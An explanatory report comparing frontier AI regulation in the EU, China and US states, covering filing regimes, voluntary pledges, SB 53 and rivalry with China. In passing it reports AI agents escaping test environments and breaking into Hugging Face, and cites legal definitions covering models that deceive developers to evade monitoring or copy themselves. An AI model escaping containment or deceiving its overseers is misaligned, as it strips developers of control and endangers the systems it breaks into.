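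On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before. In the cases journalists have described, however, it has so far only asked questions.

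The AI Office also has few staff for its work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. The threshold makes this possible because few companies can afford to cross it.

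### China: narrow rules, written quickly

China has no general AI law. Its regulators write rules for one technology or use at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. These rules rest on broader laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Ministries can issue the rules without a legislative vote, which helps explain how quickly they appear.

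China introduced two sets of rules before its first chatbots appeared. From 1 March 2022, companies had ten working days after starting a service to file details of any algorithm it used to recommend content, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. From 10 January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" covered AI-made text, voices, faces and video. Companies had to label material that might mislead people, check users' identities, and tell users to get a person's consent before altering that person's face or voice. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

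The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, the same day that Alibaba presented its chatbot. The draft included requirements that no developer could meet, such as guaranteeing that everything a model wrote would be true. In July the CAC and six other government bodies issued a milder final version, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes them as the country's first rules specific to generative AI.

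| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt, if the organisation offers no service to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee its truth and accuracy | Companies must take effective steps to improve its quality |
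| After a banned answer | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report the case, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment before launch | All public services | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No amount of their own; penalties come from other laws |

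The political limits stayed almost unchanged. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that calls for the overthrow of the state. The requirements the government relaxed were those that developers found technically hard to meet, which suggests that it listened to companies about feasibility.

### How a Chinese chatbot gets its number

The security assessment comes before launch, unlike the algorithm filing of 2022. A technical document from February 2024, since supplemented by a national standard, describes how companies should carry it out. They must check samples of their training data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They must then compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

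The company needs one list of questions the chatbot should refuse and another of questions it should answer, including some about Chinese history and politics. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the sample from the first list and no more than 5% of the sample from the second, so one that refuses every sensitive question would fail.

The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes them to the national office. This is called *bei'an*, Chinese for putting something on file, and the Interim Measures do not call it a licence. But officials test the model themselves and can refuse to accept the filing, so the process is de facto licensing. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed at its first attempt, without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

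The requirement affected the first launches. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but gave access only to invited users. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, after the CAC had cleared it along with several competitors.

The process has not kept the number of services low. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). A further 955 apps had registered with local offices, a lighter procedure for products that use another provider's filed model. Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (2026). New filings have held steady at 120 to 133 every two months, while new registrations rose from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October. Most of the recent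 growth therefore comes from companies that build on models that have already been filed.

China's newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover human-like AI services that offer the public a continuing emotional relationship, such as AI companions. Hong Kong China News Agency's *China Implements Measures on Human-like AI Interaction* (2026) notes that customer service, work assistants and question-answering are exempt if they offer no such relationship. Companies may not flatter users excessively or encourage dependence, and they must remind users who seem dependent that they are talking to an AI. Guo (2026), in *New Rules on Human-like AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, adds that the rules provide for security assessments and algorithm filing.

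According to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable the custom agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, before the rules took effect. The rules thus changed products already in use. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao) lists two other Chinese measures from the same month, on AI ethics and AI agents.

### One chatbot, two launches

Suppose a company has trained its own model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and signed the whole Code of Practice. It wants to launch a free, general-purpose chatbot, which is not a companion, in France and China, and has a subsidiary in each country.

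| Stage | France, under EU rules | China |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations; assess and reduce risks | No filing yet, but keep records of the data for the later assessment |
| Before launch | Test for dangerous abilities; prepare the documentation, copyright policy and data summary; write the safety report for the AI Office | Run the question tests; submit the security assessment; wait for the CAC to accept the filing |
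| Launch day | Open when the company chooses; tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | Open only with a filing number, and display it with the model's name |
| After launch | Report serious incidents, within two days for the worst disruption of critical infrastructure; keep the documents up to date; answer the AI Office's questions | File the algorithm within ten working days if this is still outstanding; check users' identities; remove banned content, correct the model and report to the authorities |

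Both the EU and China also require the company to mark the chatbot's output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The EU requirement is one of the transparency rules described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It took effect in August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market.

The company could launch in France on the day it finished its paperwork, and the AI Office might find a fault in the tests only later. In China it would have to wait, perhaps for months, while officials examined the chatbot's answers. The delay gives the CAC a chance to stop a bad product before anyone uses it. But the Chinese tests concentrate on what a chatbot says, so they would be a poor way to find out whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. The European duties cover that danger, although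 the company does most of the testing itself.

A small French firm that adapted the chatbot for hotel bookings would have few duties of its own beyond telling guests that they are talking to an AI. A Chinese firm doing the same through an API would have to register with its local CAC office and display the underlying model's filing number.

### What the triggers miss

China's exemption is the clearer of the two. Under the Interim Measures, a company has nothing to file if it keeps a generative model for its own staff or sells only to customers abroad, however capable the model is. The measures also regulate services rather than model weights, so a developer needs a filing to run a public chatbot in China but not to publish the model for foreigners to download.

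Updates are another weak point, since companies often change hosted chatbots. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing details of only one of more than 1,200 services. Small changes may not require a new entry, but together they can make a model very different from the version officials tested.

It is harder to establish when duties begin in the EU, because the Act covers some work before release and exempts other work. A developer must notify the Commission of a large model while it is still in training, and must manage systemic risk throughout the model's life. But the Act exempts research and testing before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*.

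These provisions can be reconciled if oversight depends on what the company plans to do with the model. According to a view reported in The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office has a legal basis to oversee a model such as Anthropic's Mythos from the start of training if Anthropic plans to offer it in the EU. This would explain the early notification, which would be pointless if the rules applied only after launch. But a company could then weaken the AI Office's claim by saying it had no such plans.

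The break-ins of summer 2026 may settle part of the question. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin notes that lawyers told reporters the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An escape happens outside the laboratory, but nobody planned it as a trial, so this exception fits awkwardly. The Commission has a better argument if the company later sold the same model in Europe, because it can then ask how the company managed the risks during development.

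The Act is even harder to apply to long-term internal deployment, but Pistillo, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that it can cover such use. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of an AI system, and the definition of a system does not require outside users. The research exemption covers only models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it would not cover a model that also writes code for products or helps the personnel department.

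This reading is plausible for a system used in an office in Paris. The Act's preamble supports it by treating a general-purpose model as placed on the market when the developer builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. But the reading would leave large gaps. The preamble makes an exception for models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. The reading would also cover a company's own use only if it takes place in the EU, and the companies with the most capable models do most of their research in the United States.

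## How company promises became government rules

In the United States, rules for frontier models mostly began as promises by the companies that build them. In July 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would test new models for serious dangers and publish the results. Three states have since written a version of that promise into law.

### A proposal to license models

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. He proposed a new agency that would set safety standards and could revoke the licences of companies that ignored them. Companies would test their models for specific dangers, such as the ability to copy themselves onto other computers, and independent experts would audit them. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted rules for risky uses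 of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

Critics suspected that OpenAI supported licensing because smaller rivals would struggle to get licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a plan for a licensing body that September, but Congress did not pass it. By May 2025 Altman had turned against licensing. According to the Washington Post, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the US lead in AI.

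### Eight pledges to the White House

The White House could collect promises much faster than Congress could pass a law. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. The first was to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find flaws, a practice called red-teaming. The tests were to cover chemical, biological and nuclear threats, hacking, a model's control of other systems, and harm to society. Another commitment was to publish reports on each model's abilities, failures and safety test results. The rest included protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and marking AI-made images and sound.

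Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it covered nothing that people were already using. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but the White House set up no way to check compliance.

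### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden made part of the promise compulsory on 30 October 2023. His *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Commerce Department to make developers of very large models report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their red-teaming results. The dangers it listed, including biological weapons, attacks on software flaws and models that copy themselves, closely resembled those in the pledges.

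Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold the EU later adopted. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold but not the American one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the American threshold was 10²³ operations.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report any that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The government could therefore learn who was able to train such a model before anyone did.

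The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Biden therefore did not need a vote in Congress, but the order required companies only to supply information. They reported to the government, not the public, and the reporting rules gave officials no power to stop a release.

A president can easily remove a rule that a predecessor made alone. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments outlasted the order because nobody withdrew them.

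### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain tried to involve governments in testing AI models. At the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, and Britain created the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) to carry out the tests.

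Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had no legal right to see companies' models. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let it examine their models before release. Cooperation improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would describe the level of risk the company considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The White House pledges had not covered what should happen after a bad test result. But each company chose its own thresholds, and again there was no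 penalty for ignoring them.

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises to the White House by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

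The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, which had signed a year later than the first group, scored 13%. The answers to individual questions are more revealing:

| What the company's own documents showed | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It described its model's abilities | 16 |
| It named inappropriate uses | 15 |
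| It tested for all the dangers listed in the pledge | 2 |
| It shared non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| It had a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Every company described what its model could do, which is also good advertising. Far fewer could show that they had done the costly things. On the protection of model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The study also gives 22.9% for this average, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.)

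These scores measure published evidence, so a company got no credit for a promise it kept without disclosing that it had. This matters most for security, where publishing every detail would help thieves. The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything, because it did not score the companies before they signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. For example, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for months and published a system card before it made any pledge.

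SaferAI, the non-profit that campaigned for active enforcement in Europe, found similarly poor results when it examined the Seoul promise. In December 2025 it scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. The frameworks generally did not quantify the risk the company would accept or specify when it would pause development. SaferAI's standard is high for such a young industry, but the companies' main promise in Seoul was to set a clear stopping point.

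Companies also faced no legal consequences for missing deadlines. Google, which had made the White House pledge, published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. xAI, which had made the Seoul pledge, did the same with Grok 4.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislature tried to make the whole promise legally binding, including the part about stopping. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (Kuang, CalMatters, 2026) lists the bill's other main requirements as outside audits, a "kill switch" to shut a model down, and clearer liability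 for harm. Several of the largest developers, though not all, fiercely opposed the bill.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought the bill could hold back useful innovation at large companies. He also objected that its rules depended on a model's size and not on where people used it, though smaller models might be just as dangerous. R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* quotes his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading.

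The objection about size cannot have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differed much more in what they required of companies above that threshold.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025 and called its approach "trust but verify". Companies would decide how to manage the risks, since they knew the technology best, but would have to disclose enough for outsiders to check how they did it. In July, Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow this approach, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. An analysis for the California Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

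Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out four main duties. Developers must:

- publish a safety framework;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before making it available to others;
- send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- report critical safety incidents.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, roughly as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk assessments that companies send to the emergency office cover models used internally, which the public might otherwise not know about.

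Much of this turned existing paperwork into a legal requirement. A company meets the duty to report on a new model if its system card contains the required information. The deadline and the penalty are new. If Google released a frontier model today and published its safety report 22 days later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the state attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. A company must also follow its own framework and may not mislead the public about whether it has.

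Industry lobbying weakened the bill, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but the final one requires none. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell reports that late amendments also reduced the number of people the law protects if they report a danger. The main protections now apply to employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have less protection than the law's publicity suggests.

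### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 only after negotiating changes, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, which dropped the ban and greatly reduced the fines, became law on 27 March 2026.

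Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws share one core template.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
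| What they must publish | A safety framework; a report on each new model by the day of release | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
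| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

Small firms that build on another company's model have none of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that in New York, a company that only licenses or hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes. This is much weaker than the licence Altman described in 2023, because the company has to report information about itself but does not have to prove that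 its model is safe.

The Illinois audit is the largest addition to the template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids any financial interest between auditor and company and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but its task is to check whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means following its own framework. A company that followed a lax framework could therefore receive a good report.

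### SB 53 in its first year

California's law has been in force longest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. A government that does not yet know which rules would work can first make companies produce the information it needs to write them. How well this works depends on decisions California is still making, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. The report also finds that the state needs more organisations able to evaluate models, since nobody can verify a company's statements without them.

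When a company's own framework sets the legal standard, vague wording in it can protect the company. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

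A company can also change the standard by revising its framework. If the change is important, the company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law makes such changes hard to hide, but a company can still drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave up its commitment to stop training if safeguards fell behind.

The summer's break-ins exposed a larger gap in the definition of a critical incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it reaches the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into Hugging Face without injuring anyone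 probably falls outside the definition. California's officials seem to have worried about this too. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition to cover the incidents that companies had recently disclosed.

The fines are unlikely to worry any company. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with full duties, which takes in just over $500 million a year. The EU can fine the same company at least fifteen times as much for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. In California, the larger risk for a company is probably embarrassment, or a lawsuit in which someone uses its published promises against it.

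### Who decided what the laws require

Supporters of this approach argue that lawmakers could not have written good detailed rules in 2025. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) valued SB 53 for the evidence it would generate. Legislators could copy what companies were already doing, which also removed the objection that no company could comply. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that without a legal minimum, competition would tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Since several companies had hurried their testing, that is a good reason to put into law even a promise that most companies are keeping.

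The other reading is that companies wrote their own regulation. They designed the safety frameworks and system cards, they still choose the thresholds, and their lobbying helped to remove parts of the bills they disliked. Few people know the subject, too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the leaders of the group behind the *California Report*, also worked on the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has gone to OpenAI. A third contributor, Michael Chen, now works for the California emergency office that receives the companies' reports. These moves, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose, show how heavily a government depends on a few experts whom the companies also want to hire, but not that anyone favoured an employer.

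This reading explains less about who started the bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53's official sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The law also imposes duties that the companies had not pledged to take on, such as protecting whistleblowers and regularly reporting to the state on the risks of internal use.

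Comparing the laws with the promises backs the supporters' account of why a law passed at all and the critics' account of what it left out. Companies had promised to test, to publish and, in Seoul, to hold back a model that was too dangerous. The state laws enforce the publishing and whatever testing a company has written into its framework. None of them bans the release of a dangerous model. Legislators in California and New York voted for such a ban, but the governor of each state removed it. A large developer in California must describe how test results affect its decision to release a model, but it can still lawfully release the model if its framework allows that.

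It is hard to know whether California could have passed a stronger law. A majority of its legislators had voted for SB 1047, so the obstacle was the governor and the companies that lobbied him. He might have accepted something between the two bills. A weak law can make a stronger one easier to pass later, because officials gain experience and companies get used to supervision, but it can also let politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Republicans in Washington have also tried to override state AI laws, which gave states a reason to keep their laws modest and similar.

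In 2026 Newsom moved back towards the bill he had vetoed. In September he signed two laws on outside checks. SB 813 creates a system for approving organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Kuang notes that neither law requires companies to use these assessors or auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI said that month that they would accept outside monitoring anyway. Newsom's order of 18 September also asked officials to study a kill switch, auditors based inside the laboratories, and independent checks of the safety frameworks.

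In their November report, the officials recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would require independent testing from training onwards and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. These powers would need new legislation, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

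## How rivalry between countries holds oversight back

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that a country that adopts them would fall behind rivals that don't. Since January 2025, this argument has helped to remove, weaken or postpone rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain. Companies make a similar argument about their competitors, but countries also compete for military power, and no higher authority can make them all follow the same rule.

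### Why a country might fear acting alone

If the United States made every frontier model pass a six-month review before release and China did not, the United States would go from four months ahead in released models to two months behind. This assumes that the four-month gap AISI measured on short hacking tasks holds for other abilities.

If oversight delayed American releases, customers abroad would start to choose Chinese models, and investors would put their money in countries where companies could sell sooner. The United States might also lose military advantage, since a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,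 Bessent says* (2026).

The leading country also gains influence over standards. A foreign ministry or school system that builds its services on one country's models tends to adopt that country's technical formats and content rules too, and switching later is expensive. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 therefore promotes exporting complete AI packages to allies so that they do not come to depend on China, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan*. China is seeking many of the same customers. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

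The argument is also about safety. If other countries release dangerous models anyway, people in the cautious country face the same dangers, and their government has less technical knowledge and less influence over what happens next.

How much ground a country loses to its rivals by regulating AI depends on the rule. A pause in training would set it back by the full length of the pause. A review before release delays sales, but in the meantime the company can keep developing its next model and the armed forces can use the current one. A requirement to publish test results takes some staff time. In American politics, opponents of regulation have argued against all three kinds of rule on the grounds that they would help rival countries.

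### The United States

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and told officials to find and undo any agency actions taken under Biden's order that hindered that aim.

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order six months earlier, so DeepSeek did not cause the change in policy, but it made the rivalry argument much easier to believe. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrowing, and asked for federal protection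 from state AI laws.

Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February at the Paris summit, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he warned European governments against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but China signed it.

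With few federal rules left to remove, the administration and its allies in Congress turned to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that 50 sets of rules would help China. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, as did groups that wanted to protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to drop it. But the law firm Arnold & Porter concluded from the debate that fewer than 50 senators supported overriding state laws, and most bills need 60 votes.

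Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, his order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and states with listed laws could lose money from a federal broadband programme. The order also called for legislation to override state laws, with exceptions for child safety rules and some others.

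An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, and courts may reject the threat to withhold money from states. Morrison Foerster notes that the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a low drinking age, because the condition was related to road safety and the sum was modest. The Court struck down a threat to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money. States also kept passing AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026.

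On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would set federal AI rules in exchange for limiting state ones. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

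In September, Senate negotiators went further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

| Proposal | Effect on the states | Federal rules offered in exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
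| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and possible loss of federal money | A possible disclosure standard | Cannot cancel state laws by itself |
| House draft, June 2026 | No laws on model development for three years | Duties on catastrophic risk, with audits twice a year | Not law |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law overrides state AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block models | Not law |

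Supporters of federal preemption of state AI rules first offered almost nothing in return, but they now offer federal requirements that go beyond any state's. Rivalry with China was enough to stop new federal rules, because that took only inaction, but it has not produced enough votes to remove state rules.

### Europe's Digital Omnibus

European politicians worry about falling behind both the United States and China. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act.

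On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted the duties for AI systems with high-risk uses to start once technical standards were ready. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates and agreed on them in May 2026.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
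| Rules for high-risk AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

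As the last row shows, the EU gave banks and employers another 16 months before its rules on credit and hiring software apply, in large part because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadline in 2025. Companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing exactly how. Worry about competitiveness made governments willing to wait for the standards and probably influenced how long they were willing to wait. But the EU's rules for the most capable models started on time, which fits poorly with the idea that it was clearing the way for a race with America and China.

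### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won the election that July, but the new government said in its legislative programme only that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. They delayed it again that June to prepare a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

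Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation in September 2026, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI law. The government has no timetable for such a law.

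Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said that AI tools seemed to have enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The cybersecurity bill he promised to pass will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It therefore adds duties mainly for potential targets of AI-assisted attacks, while Britain does not yet have a law for the companies that build the models.

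### Does regulation slow a country's developers?

Some regulation reduces innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found that Europe's data protection law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. But most apps come from small developers, for whom a few weeks of legal work can make a product not worth developing. The American state laws place their full duties only on much larger companies.

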